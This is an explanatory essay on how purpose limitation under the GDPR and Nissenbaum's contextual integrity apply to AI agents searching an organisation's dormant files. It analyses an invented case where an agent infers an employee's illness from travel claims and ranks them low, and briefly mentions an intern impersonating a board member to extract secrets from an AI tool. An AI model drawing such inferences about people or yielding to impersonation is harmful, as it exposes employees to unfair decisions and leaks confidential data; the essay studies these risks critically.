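# Purpose limitation for AI agents with broad access to an organisation's documents

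## What an AI agent changes about old files

Under purpose limitation, a rule of data protection law, an organisation that collects personal data for a stated purpose may not then use it in a way incompatible with that purpose. In the European Union, the rule binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and is legally responsible for it. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, people keep their privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. Under those norms, a family doctor may pass a diagnosis to a surgeon but not to the patient's employer.

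Purpose limitation and contextual integrity both predate AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own searches and tool calls. Organisations are now connecting agents to their mail, chat, shared drives, wikis and records systems. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a survey of 327 IT and security managers at American and British organisations with at least 500 staff, conducted by Syskit, a firm that sells governance software for Microsoft 365. It found that 76% of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data. Many of the files in such systems are dormant, meaning that the organisation still has them but no longer uses them for the task that produced them. An agent can search dormant files as easily as recent ones, and for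 tasks their writers never had in mind. Whether either idea can restrain that is an open question.

### How an agent reaches a file

An agent gets into a document store through a connector, software that passes its requests to the mail, chat or file service and returns the results. OpenAI's announcement *Work smarter with your company knowledge in ChatGPT* lists Slack, SharePoint, Google Drive and GitHub among the services users could connect. In its example, ChatGPT prepares a briefing for a client call from recent channel messages, emails with the client, notes of the last call and support tickets.

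Most connectors use inherited permissions, so the agent may read whatever the user or account it acts for may read. According to Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide*, the company's model Claude can search the user's mail, any shared mailbox to which the user has delegate access, calendars, Teams chats, and the SharePoint and OneDrive files the user can already open. An administrator can switch off a whole category, such as mail, but cannot restrict the connector to chosen SharePoint sites, because the underlying search covers the whole organisation. Which sites Claude can search therefore depends on the user's own access rights.

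As OpenAI explains on its help page *Company knowledge in ChatGPT*, administrators can connect some sources for everybody at once, though each member can still retrieve only what they are already allowed to see. But in the Syskit survey, 9% of organisations let an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it. If a head of personnel set up such an agent for general use, it could answer a junior colleague's questions using the head of personnel's files.

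In all these arrangements, the permission belongs to a person or an account and doesn't record why they have it. A manager who has access to expense claims in order to approve them can open them for any purpose. If that manager starts one agent to check expenses and another to plan staffing, both agents can therefore reach the same files.

An agent with permission to open millions of pages still has to find the right one. It usually does this through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means searching a document store and giving the passages found to a language model before it answers. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's federal and state data protection authorities, describes the steps in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short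 passages, in the simplest case after a fixed number of characters. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The software stores the passages and their vectors in a database. When a question arrives, the same embedding model turns it into a vector, and a component called the retriever picks out the passages with the nearest vectors. The software adds those passages to the question, and the language model answers from the enlarged prompt.

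The software assembles a new prompt each time without retraining the model, so deleting a passage from the store and the database keeps it out of later prompts. This is much easier than removing a fact that a model learned in training.

The most important change for old files is that the agent searches by meaning. Microsoft gives an example in its description of the index behind its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. When a user looks for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work, the search also covers related words such as "elated" and "amazed". Someone searching an old shared drive by keyword had to guess the words the writer had used, but search by meaning makes this largely unnecessary.

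### Why repeated searches matter

A single search of this kind can miss relevant passages. The retriever returns passages that resemble the question, but the Datenschutzkonferenz points out that passages can belong together logically without resembling each other. The language model may then receive only part of a chain of reasoning that runs through several documents. The Datenschutzkonferenz adds in a footnote that developers are trying to overcome this with agents, which can send the retriever several queries one after another.

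Suppose a purchasing manager asks which contracts are at risk next year. The first search finds a memo saying that a supplier will close its plant in Leeds. The contracts identify the plant only by a site code, so the search misses them. An agent can use each result to choose its next search. It can search for "Leeds", find a list that matches plants to codes, and then search for the code.

The research agent in *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of agents that search both company files and the open web, works this way. At each stage, or "hop", its planning prompt requires the model either to issue more searches or to return an empty list, which ends the search. An empty list is invalid if the agent has found nothing yet, so it must issue a search. Useful documents from earlier hops stay available on later ones.

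The same persistence makes aggregation possible, which means combining individually harmless pieces of information into something harmful. Harmless fragments about a person, such as a parking form and a train ticket, usually have little wording in common, but they share a name, a date or a place that a second query can search for. Once the fragments are in one prompt, the model can relate them to each other. Because a single search missed these links, the people in the files had some accidental protection. Engineers have good commercial reasons to remove that limitation, since the purchasing manager needs the agent to find the contracts.

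### Why so much old material lies within reach

British government departments have documented their dormant files unusually well. The Cabinet Office's *Better Information for Better Government* (2017) describes how, in the paper era, a record sat in one place, and when its short-term use ended its owner decided whether to destroy it or send it to the archive. By the mid-2000s officials did most of their work by email and word processor, and departments asked them to copy important items into a separate records system. Sir Alex Allan's *Digital Records Review* (2015), written for the government, found that this was burdensome and that officials mostly didn't do it, which left almost all departments with a mass of badly organised data on shared drives. The Cabinet Office judged much of what had accumulated over fifteen to twenty years "almost impossible to search effectively".

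Cloud storage then removed the last reason to delete old files, which was running out of space. In *Trimming the Terabytes* (2026), staff at the UK's business and trade department report that about 66% of their SharePoint storage was old versions of files, which the software saves automatically as people edit. Some libraries held up to 500 versions of each file. The team deleted about 60 terabytes, and nobody reported missing any of it. At the Cabinet Office, the number of stored digital objects rose from 305 million in 2018–19 to 634 million in 2021–22 before an automated disposal system halted the rise, according to UKAuthority's *Cabinet Office applies algorithm for data disposal*.

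It is harder to say how much of a typical document store is dormant. *Privacy after search* (2026), a slide deck from the New Zealand consultancy Information Leadership, puts redundant, obsolete or trivial content at 60–80% and attributes this to "most studies" without naming one. I would not rely on that range, and it doesn't measure dormancy, since a dormant file need not be trivial.

Access rights pile up as files do, because nobody has a reason to withdraw them. The consultancy's slides illustrate this with an employee called Margaret, who over 22 years gains access to a personnel folder, a salary review, restructuring files and board papers, and loses none of it. The Syskit survey figures that Poireault reports suggest that excessive access is common. Of the organisations surveyed, 41% had SharePoint sites open to all staff, 35% still made former employees' files available to current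 users, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Only 43% had finished a thorough review of permissions before switching on their AI tools. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because Syskit sells a remedy for these problems and the managers were describing their own systems. Still, although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour.

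### Practical obscurity

For years this disorder did little harm, because nobody could read all the files. In *Conquering the Digital Heap*, Canning (2023), who ran digital records at the Cabinet Office, describes one unsorted collection of over 11 million files. The office estimated that one person would need 59 years to read them. Even that would mean getting through around 850 files per working day, too many to read properly.

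Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection information has when people are allowed to see it but finding it takes effort. The phrase comes from the American government's argument in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. A CBS correspondent and a press freedom group had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of the Medico family, whose company had defence contracts. By the time the case reached the Court, only Charles Medico's record was in dispute. The requesters argued that any arrests and convictions were already public, so Medico had almost no privacy interest in a summary of them.

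The Court disagreed. It saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by diligently searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. It reasoned that a compilation can affect privacy more than its separate items do together. The justices also drew on an earlier case about disciplinary summaries that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 squadron noticeboards. A former cadet kept a privacy interest in them because colleagues who had once been free to read them might since have wholly forgotten the matter. An employee whose old records sit on a shared drive is in a similar position.

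The decision does not apply as law in the workplace, because it interprets one exemption in the Freedom of Information Act and concerns release to the public, whereas an agent usually serves people already inside the organisation. The facts are also worse for an agent than they were for the FBI. The FBI had compiled its summary before anyone asked for it, and the Court treated the money spent on compiling and indexing it as evidence that the underlying items were not freely available. An agent compiles on request, about whichever person the task concerns, and this removes most of the expense that had kept the items obscure.

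In *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells monitoring for AI agents, says that the designers of permission systems had counted on friction to deter over-curious humans, but agents do not get frustrated or tired. One reply is that obscurity was never a proper safeguard, since a nosy employee with enough time could always get past it, and that organisations should fix their permissions. That would help Margaret's employer, but it would not stop an agent from using files for a different purpose from the one for which the right people can open them.

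With some products, archived files are harder for an AI agent to reach than files that were simply forgotten. Anthropic's connector does not search the separate Online Archive mailbox, where a retention policy may have moved old messages, and Microsoft's index leaves out archived SharePoint data.

### Reading, inferring and disclosing

Discussions of agents and old files often fail to distinguish between an agent reading a file, inferring a fact from it, and disclosing or acting on that fact.

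Permissions control what an agent can read, and logs record what it has read. According to Anthropic, each request its connector makes to Microsoft's services leaves an entry in the organisation's audit log with the time, user, operation and resource.

An inference is a fact about a person that the agent works out from other information and that no source file states. The model produces it while processing its prompt. Access rules attach to files, so no administrator could have restricted this fact or labelled it confidential beforehand. Unless the organisation also keeps the model's intermediate text, the only record is a series of file reads that look ordinary.

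Disclosure can happen without any inference. Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles (2026), in *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data*, imagine an intern who claims to be a board member when using a company's new AI tool and receives a list of acquisition targets from old board minutes. The minutes stated the secret outright, and the failure was in access control. Other disclosures are less obvious. When a user shares a Claude chat, colleagues see the answer without the retrieved material behind it, so a conclusion can reach people who have never seen its sources. An agent that also searches the web can reveal information in its queries, which is why the prompt in *MosaicLeaks* warns that outsiders may see them.

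Some agents can act as well as read. Anthropic lists the tools that send mail, change calendars or delete files separately from those that only read, and users must confirm every message Claude posts to an existing Teams chat or channel. But an agent without such tools can still score or shortlist people, and a manager can act on the list without learning what it was based on.

### An invented staffing decision

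In 2026 a manager asks an agent to staff a two-year project and rank the candidates. The agent searches only the files the manager is permitted to see. It finds one employee's travel claims from 2021 for repeated trips to a town with a specialist hospital, their 2022 request for a parking space near the entrance, and recurring private entries in their calendar. It infers a serious illness from these records and ranks the employee low.

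A search for "illness" might have returned none of the three records. A search for people's availability could plausibly find the calendar entries, and a further search for the employee's name could find the travel claims and the parking request. The employee filed the claims to be reimbursed, made the request to get a parking space, and kept the calendar so that colleagues could arrange meetings. No one gained unauthorised access to any of these records. If the manager sees only a ranked list of names, the agent has not disclosed the illness to anyone, but it has read the files, inferred the illness and acted on that inference.

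The inference may also be false. The employee might have been visiting a parent in that hospital, or a client in the same town, and might have wanted the parking space because of a broken ankle. The ranking would be the same, and neither the manager nor the employee would have any particular reason to question it.

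## The legal rule on reusing personal data, applied to an agent

In the invented staffing decision, the agent opened only files the manager was allowed to open, so the employer's access rules could not have stopped it. Purpose limitation governs what an organisation does with a file once it is open. In the EU, the rule comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process them further "in a manner that is incompatible with those purposes".

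This wording allows new uses that are compatible. European rules were once stricter. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from an advisory body of the EU's data protection authorities, traces the rule to a 1973 Council of Europe resolution that barred companies from using stored information for any other purpose without authorisation. The Council of Europe's Convention 108, opened for signature in 1981, narrowed the ban to incompatible uses, and the EU adopted the narrower wording in its 1995 data protection directive. The opinion interprets that directive, which the GDPR has since replaced, but the rule has hardly changed. Several of the opinion's examples come from workplaces.

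### What "specified" and "compatible" mean

According to the Working Party, an organisation must specify its purpose by the time it collects the data, in enough detail to show which uses the purpose covers and which it does not. "Marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail. How much detail is needed depends on the setting. An employer need not tell job applicants that it will use their CVs to fill the vacancy, but it must tell them if it also wants to use the CVs for promotions or internal transfers.

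Nobody wrote a statement of purpose on the parking request in the staffing example, but the employer still isn't free to pick one now. Where an organisation has specified its purpose badly or not at all, the Working Party would reconstruct it from the facts and from what the people concerned could reasonably expect. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office agrees, and under its guidance *Principle (b)*, revised in March 2026, an obvious purpose that people already know about counts as the specified one. This probably covers a great many dormant files, since people usually know what a form at work is for when they fill it in.

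To decide whether a new use is compatible with the original purpose, the Working Party asks what a reasonable person in the individual's position would expect. It rejects a purely formal comparison of the new use with the written purpose, because that would encourage organisations to write ever more legalistic purposes. A firm that delivers vegetable boxes can obviously use a customer's address for each week's delivery, but it needs to assess compatibility more carefully before sending the customer offers for its dairy products.

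Article 6(4) of the GDPR turns this approach into a compatibility test with five factors:

1. any link between the original purpose and the new one;
2. the context in which the organisation collected the data, in particular its relationship with the people concerned;
3. the nature of the data, in particular whether they include criminal records or special category data, meaning data that reveal health, sexual orientation, religion, politics and similar matters;
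4. the possible consequences of the new use for those people;
5. appropriate safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The list is open-ended and doesn't weight the factors. The Working Party's version had four factors because it combined nature and consequences. The Working Party thought a good result on one factor could sometimes make up for a poor result on another. A controller can skip the test if the person consents to the new use, or if a law authorises that use to protect an important public interest such as preventing crime.

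### How the rule differs from its neighbours

Other GDPR rules apply to the same files, and an organisation can comply with one rule while breaking another, as the employee's travel claims from 2021 illustrate.

Data minimisation limits an organisation to the personal data it needs for its purpose, but doesn't restrict the purpose itself. If the accounts team needs only dates and amounts to pay a claim, an agent that also retrieves the employee's hotel correspondence breaks this rule, even though the purpose is still reimbursement. An agent that reads a single line of the claim to guess at somebody's health uses very little data, but for the wrong purpose.

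Storage limitation concerns how long an organisation may keep data in identifiable form. An employer may have to keep expense claims for years in case of a tax audit, so the 2021 claims can lawfully stay on the drive in 2026, but using them for staffing is still a different purpose. A compatible reuse can also breach storage limitation. In its Digi ruling, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that copying customer data into a test database could be compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, but it did not accept that the company could keep the copy after it had finished testing.

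The organisation also needs a legal basis from the six grounds in Article 6(1). These include consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, and the organisation's legitimate interests where the person's rights do not override them. The Working Party insisted that compatibility and legal basis are separate requirements, so an employer's legitimate interest in good staffing does not make an incompatible use lawful. The European Commission's draft of the GDPR would have allowed incompatible uses if the organisation had almost any new legal basis. The Working Party asked legislators to delete that clause and to write its list of compatibility factors into the law, and the final Article 6(4) follows its advice fairly closely.

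It remains unclear whether a compatible use needs its own legal basis. Recital 50, in the GDPR's preamble, suggests that the original basis is enough. Special category data also need an exception under Article 9, whatever the outcome of the compatibility test.

### The staffing decision under the five factors

The agent's new purpose is to rank employees for a two-year project. The travel claims and the parking request have no link to that purpose except that the same employer holds them. But the employee kept the calendar so that colleagues could see when they were free, and a manager planning a project has a closely related reason to look at it. That link covers checking whether Tuesday afternoon is taken, but not working out what a run of private appointments might mean.

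The employment context counts against the employer. The Working Party wants a stricter assessment where people had little choice about handing over their data, and employees have to file a claim to get their money back. It gives two similar examples. In one, a company installs a security camera at its entrance and then uses the recordings to show that the receptionist is often away from her desk. In the other, a bus company makes drivers blow into a breathalyser before each shift and secretly uses the time stamps to check whether they arrived on time. The Working Party finds strong signs of incompatibility in both, because a reasonable employee would have assumed the camera and the breathalyser were there for safety. An employee who claimed a rail fare in 2021 would be at least as surprised to find it affecting a staffing decision five years later.

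The employer's best argument is that a rail fare and a parking space are about as ordinary as personal data can be. The Working Party considered a similar argument about a supermarket that searched loyalty-card records for customers who bought too much alcohol or fatty food. It replied that the inferences from many purchases are sensitive, even though a can of beer is not. The Court of Justice has since held, in its OT ruling, that data which reveal a sensitive fact only indirectly can be special category data. Once the agent has inferred an illness, the employer is processing health data.

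The possible consequences are serious, because the employee may lose two years of work on the project without knowing there was an inference to challenge. In another of the Working Party's examples, a government department rejects a job candidate because of a medical examination she failed two years earlier when applying to a different department. The Working Party considered that reuse incompatible, even though the two purposes were much closer than travel expenses and staffing, and an actual doctor had produced the result.

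The employer in the example applied no safeguards. It could have told staff about the new use, or required the agent to list the records behind each ranking. Pseudonymisation would achieve little, because the employer needs names to staff the project. The most effective safeguard would be to keep expense and parking records out of staffing searches, so that the question of compatibility would not arise.

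So the use of the travel claims and the parking request is incompatible with the purposes for which the employer collected them. Checking the calendar for availability is compatible with its purpose, but inferring illness from it is not. Even if every use had been compatible, the ranking would still have breached Article 9, because none of the exceptions fits. One covers assessments of a person's working capacity, but only by or under the responsibility of a professional bound by secrecy. Consent is also doubtful, because an employee asked by their own manager may not feel free to refuse.

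The rule can allow an agent to use old files. If the agent had found a 2019 project report in which the employee described running a similar project, the link between the old and new purposes would be close, the employee would probably expect their manager to take the report into account, and the data would not be sensitive. But the controller is supposed to assess these factors before the new use begins, and in the example the agent ran one search after another without anyone making that assessment.

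### Whether "helping staff work" is a purpose

An employer might try to avoid the test by declaring one broad purpose for everything, such as helping staff do their work. This seems unlikely to succeed. The Working Party wants a purpose to show which uses it excludes, and helping staff do their work excludes almost nothing that happens in an office. It is vaguer than "IT-security purposes", which is already too vague to meet that standard.

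The Working Party accepts umbrella purposes that cover several related operations. For example, an office processing a benefit claim can check the claimant's identity, their eligibility and other agencies' records under one purpose. But the Working Party warns against using a broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to the original one. Paying expenses and choosing project staff have little in common except that both involve people on the payroll.

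The declaration would also come too late. The employee filed the travel claims in 2021, and an announcement the employer makes when it installs an agent in 2026 cannot change what they were for. A more promising approach is to specify purposes by task. "Find out who is free between March and June" is specific enough to compare with the purpose of a calendar. The agent would then have many purposes in a day, and its operator would need a way to record which one applied to each search.

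### Searches that show nobody anything

When the agent searches the travel claims, it is processing them even if the manager never sees them, because the GDPR's definition of processing includes retrieving and consulting data. Indexing the claims was also processing. The Working Party treats everything done with data after collection, even storage, as further processing.

Whether the search is for a new purpose depends on who is searching and why. An index that helps the accounts team find a travel claim serves the purpose for which the employee filed it. When the staffing agent queries the same index, the retriever may check the travel claims without returning them. Strictly speaking, the employer has then processed the claims for staffing, but this has no consequences for the employee, so the fourth factor carries very little weight. Keyword search has also scanned irrelevant files like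 this for decades.

The position changes once the retriever hands a passage to the language model, because the passage can then affect the result even if no human reads it. In one of the Working Party's examples, a department store uses loyalty-card data to predict which customers are pregnant and choose their coupons. A father complains after learning of his teenage daughter's pregnancy from the advertisements sent to the house. The store had not told anyone that she was pregnant, but the Working Party still saw a strong indication of incompatibility, mainly because of how the store had combined the data and its lack of openness with customers. For an agent, a workable test would therefore be whether a passage reached the model, which software can log.

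### When the agent chooses its own steps

The GDPR places its duties on the controller. When an agent makes some of the decisions about why and how to process data, the law firm Bristows says the controller could be the developer that designed the agent or the organisation that gave it the task. Bristows expects that courts and regulators may hold the two jointly responsible.

In the staffing example, the "why" is easy to assign to the employer, because the manager asked for the ranking on its behalf. The agent chose to use travel claims, but an employer that lets software choose the means can hardly deny responsibility for the choice. Timing is a harder problem. Bristows points out that an organisation has to inform people, find a legal basis and, for high-risk processing, write a data protection impact assessment before it starts, which is difficult if it has left the details to an agent.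 The firm concludes that organisations may have to limit what they allow an agent to do.

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026) go much further in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*. They argue that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine in advance what an autonomous agent will intend. This seems to confuse the agent's intent with the controller's purpose. An employer can write down the purpose "rank staff for this project" before the agent starts, even if nobody can predict how the agent will do it.

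Part of the objection still holds, though. The compatibility test compares the new purpose with the one for which the organisation collected the data. The employer knows the new purpose at the outset, but it doesn't know which original purposes to compare it with, because it doesn't know which of several million files the agent will open.

In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber, a company lawyer, recommends that organisations also define before deployment what data an agent may read, which outside services it may call and how long it may keep anything. Webber asks whether a purchasing agent needs entire litigation files or only a supplier's risk score. A customer support agent might see only contact details and recent transactions related to the request.

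This answers the objection well for agents with one narrow job, because somebody can do the compatibility test once for each data source. It helps much less with a general assistant that inherits its user's permissions and may get a question about staffing followed by one about expenses. Some products, such as Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector, also don't let administrators choose which SharePoint sites the agent can reach.

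### Older objections, and proposals to extend the rule

Well before AI agents arrived, legal scholars were arguing over whether purpose limitation suited modern data analysis. Zarsky (2017) argued in *Incompatible* that the GDPR's rules on purpose specification, data minimisation, automated decisions and special categories of data were each incompatible with big data analysis. Purpose specification is difficult because people who mine large datasets often look for patterns first and find a use for them later, so they cannot name the use when they collect the data.

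The Working Party distinguishes organisations that look for general trends from those that want to know about particular people. The first group can often reuse personal data if they ensure that it cannot be used in decisions about individuals, which the Working Party calls functional separation. In its example, a phone company anonymises location data so that a transport department can see where drivers speed and plan traffic-calming measures. Organisations that want to analyse or predict the behaviour of individual customers would almost always need those customers' consent.

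This suggests that Zarsky's objection is stronger for some uses of an agent than for others. A company that wants an agent to search ten years of project files to find out why projects overrun doesn't know what it is looking for, and the law already allows some flexibility in such cases. A manager who wants a ranked list of employees knows exactly what the list is for and can easily state that purpose.

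Mayer-Schönberger and Padova (2016) argue in *Regime Change?* that the GDPR tightened the rules on collecting data, but that its exception for research and statistics could, surprisingly, permit big data applications on a much larger scale than before. Under Article 5(1)(b), further processing for statistical purposes does not count as incompatible with the original purpose if the organisation applies suitable safeguards. The study of project overruns might qualify, but the staffing decision would not, because the safeguards are there to stop anyone from using the results against a particular person.

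Two proposals would extend the law in the other direction. Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), want purpose limitation to cover trained models as well as data. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose, and nobody could use it for anything else. They are concerned that a company can train a model on anonymised data, which the GDPR no longer covers, and later reuse it to screen job applicants or price insurance. That gap matters if an employer trains a model on its own files, for instance to predict who will resign, but less for an agent that retrieves files as it goes, because the personal data are still in the files and the existing rule already applies to them. The proposal is also hard to apply to general-purpose language models, because a purpose broad enough to cover everything such a model does would be as vague as "helping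 staff work".

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes that organisations should have to justify high-risk inferences about people before drawing them. An organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is accurate and reliable. The person could then challenge the inference. In the staffing example, the employer would fail all three tests, including reliability, because it has no evidence about how often people who travel to a town with a specialist hospital are ill. Purpose limitation covers the same inference only indirectly, by taking into account the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for the employee.

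But Wachter and Mittelstadt assume an organisation that knows which inferences it is going to draw, as a lender does when it builds a credit score. The employer in the example did not set out to infer anyone's health. An employer could forbid whole classes of inference in advance, such as any conclusion about health in a staffing task. Enforcing this would require some record of what the model inferred during the task, which many organisations won't have.

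### Changes in British and EU law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now amended its version. Section 71 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves the compatibility test from Article 6(4) to a new Article 8A. The change has been in force since 5 February 2026, according to the commencement table in Magrath's *Data Use and Access Act 2025*. The five factors are almost unchanged, but the third now concerns the nature of the processing, where the EU text refers to the nature of the data. This small difference may matter for agents, because it arguably makes it easier to object when an agent infers something about a person's health from rail fares.

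The larger change is a list of uses that the law treats as compatible without any test. According to the official notes to the *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025), the list covers processing necessary for detecting or preventing crime, responding to emergencies, safeguarding people at risk, collecting tax and meeting legal obligations. A British employer that uses an agent to look for expenses fraud in old travel claims can therefore skip the five factors if the search is necessary for that purpose. The list also covers processing to comply with the data protection principles, so an employer can skip the factors when it uses an agent to find and delete personal data it should no longer hold. Project staffing is not on the list, so the employer in the staffing example would still have to apply the test, with the same result.

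Other parts of the Act are stricter. An organisation that collected data on the basis of consent cannot use the five-factor test. A new use of that data is compatible only if it appears on a shorter version of the list or the person consents again. Under the Act, compatibility alone does not make processing lawful in Britain, a question Recital 50 leaves open in the EU. Ministers can add uses to the list by regulation, but only to protect certain public interests, which should rule out adding a use merely because it is convenient for an employer.

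The European Commission published its own proposed amendments to the GDPR on 19 November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks them up on the text of the regulation. The Commission's draft would keep the basic rule but make research, archiving and statistics compatible regardless of the factors in Article 6(4). It would also confirm that organisations can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI systems. The second change would not solve the employer's problem in the staffing example, which was compatibility, because it supplies only a legal basis.

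The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and make AI training easier, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, concludes that the Council's position would often ease the use of data at the expense of privacy. The European Parliament's camps were still far apart in early October, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), and Parliament and the Council have to negotiate a common text before anything changes. The amendments were still only plans in mid-November, so organisations deploying agents at the end of 2026 have to work with the GDPR's 2016 wording.

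The part of the package that matters most to employees may lie outside purpose limitation. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to Muna Turki's report of 17 November 2026 on Netzpolitik.org's page *Digitaler Omnibus*. Turki warns that misuse of data at work could become harder to uncover. Uber drivers have used the GDPR's right of access to obtain their data and defend their rights as workers. The employee the agent ranked low would probably need the same right to find out that anyone had looked at their travel claims.

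## The theory of contextual integrity, applied to an agent

In the staffing example, applying purpose limitation means comparing two uses of a travel claim, while applying contextual integrity means comparing two transfers of it, from the employee to the accounts team in 2021 and from the archive to the agent in 2026. The two approaches usually lead to the same conclusion. But the agent also inferred an illness that nobody had disclosed to it, and this is harder to assess under contextual integrity than under the law.

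The theory grew out of a puzzle about privacy in public. Most customers would object if a data broker recorded what was in their shopping trolley, even though other shoppers can see it. If privacy protected only secrets, they would have no grounds to object. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that surveillance in public is unjust because it violates the norms of the setting. She built on "spheres of justice", the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different areas of life have their own standards of fairness.

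Her article described two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal or ask about in a setting. Zimmer (2005) notes in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* that patients can properly discuss their physical condition with a doctor, but not their salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go after it is shared.

### Describing a flow

Since her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum has written both kinds as rules about flows. A flow is the passage of information from one party to another, and it has five parameters, which Nissenbaum (2019) sets out in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*:

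1. the subject, whom the information is about;
2. the sender;
3. the recipient;
4. the type of information, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
5. the transmission principle, the condition on which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, payment or a legal duty.

This description identifies people by role, such as "doctor" rather than "Person A", because a doctor's function, training and obligations matter. Nissenbaum also warns against thinking of a context as a place. Healthcare is associated with hospitals, but the context consists of the roles, activities and purposes of healthcare, wherever they occur. By that standard a shared drive isn't a context, because it may hold expense claims, pension letters and complaints about the canteen, and no single set of norms covers them all.

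In the staffing example the employee is the subject throughout. The other four parameters look like this:

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Type | Transmission principle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel claim, 2021 | Employee | Accounts team and approving manager | Journeys and costs | Condition of repayment |
| Travel claim, 2026 | Expenses archive | Agent staffing a project | Journeys and costs | Manager's access rights; employee unaware |
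| Parking request, 2022 | Employee | Whoever allots the spaces | Wish for a space near the entrance | Condition of getting the space |
| Parking request, 2026 | Shared drive | Agent staffing a project | Wish for a space near the entrance | Manager's access rights; employee unaware |
| Calendar, any week | Employee | Colleagues | Free and busy times | Openness, to arrange meetings |
| Calendar, 2026 | Calendar system | Agent staffing a project | Free and busy times | Openness, to check availability |
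| Illness, 2026 | Nobody | Agent staffing a project | Health | None |

The travel claim contains the same information in both years, but the sender, the recipient and the transmission principle have changed. The change of recipient is easy to miss because the manager who wants the ranking may be the person who approved the claim in 2021. That manager received the claim then in the role of expense approver, and the agent now fetches it for them in the role of project planner. The flow of calendar information hardly changes as long as the agent only checks availability.

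### From norms to values

Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider, in *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary*, give the current procedure for judging an information flow. The analyst identifies the context, describes the flow and compares it with the norms. If the flow conforms, the analysis ends. If it breaches a norm, or if no norm covers it (a "lacuna"), the analyst then evaluates the practice itself.

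The evaluation has three layers: who gains and who loses, what happens to general values such as fairness and autonomy, and whether the practice helps or hinders the ends of the setting. Nissenbaum illustrates the third, which is the most distinctive, with medical confidentiality. She argues that patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their own health and other people's, and so defeats the purpose of healthcare. Confidentiality can also be defended on the grounds that some patients would lose their jobs without it, but that defence requires weighing patients' interests against those of employers and advertisers.

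Expense claims work in a similar way, and the reuse fails on all three layers. The employer gains a guess about who will be available for two years, and the employee loses the project on evidence they never see. If staff find out, some will pay for journeys that might look odd instead of claiming for them, and others will fill their calendars with invented meetings. The accounts and the calendar then become less reliable for their original purposes.

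A flow of information that breaks a norm can still pass the evaluation. Nissenbaum accepts that the aims of healthcare may justify sending patients' information to public health officials, against the patients' wishes, to trace a source of disease. Similarly, an agent might compare old sickness records with building records and warn the company doctor about one floor's ventilation. This would surprise the people whose records it used, but it could well pass the evaluation.

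### The theory in symbols

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Mitchell and Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses part of the theory in a formal logic, so that a computer can check a record of messages against a set of norms. In the model, each party holds roles and knows certain facts about certain people. Sending a message adds to what the recipient knows. The logic is temporal, so a norm can refer to what happened earlier or what must happen later.

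An invented norm for a workplace, in slightly simplified notation, could be:

```
send(p, r, m) ∧ contains(m, q, health) ∧ inrole(q, employee) ∧ inrole(r, manager)
    → EARLIER send(q, p, consent)
```

Here ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if the first line is true, the second must be". If p sends r a message m containing health information about q, where q is an employee and r is a manager, then q must have sent p their consent earlier.

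This is a negative norm, which forbids a flow unless a condition holds. A positive norm permits a flow if a condition holds. A message is acceptable when it satisfies at least one positive norm and every negative norm that applies, as Datta, Blocki and colleagues explain in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*. With φ⁺ for positive norms and φ⁻ for negative ones, and ∨ for "or", that is:

```
(φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)
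```

Members of the same group used a later version of the logic to formalise two American privacy laws in full, one on health information and one on financial information.

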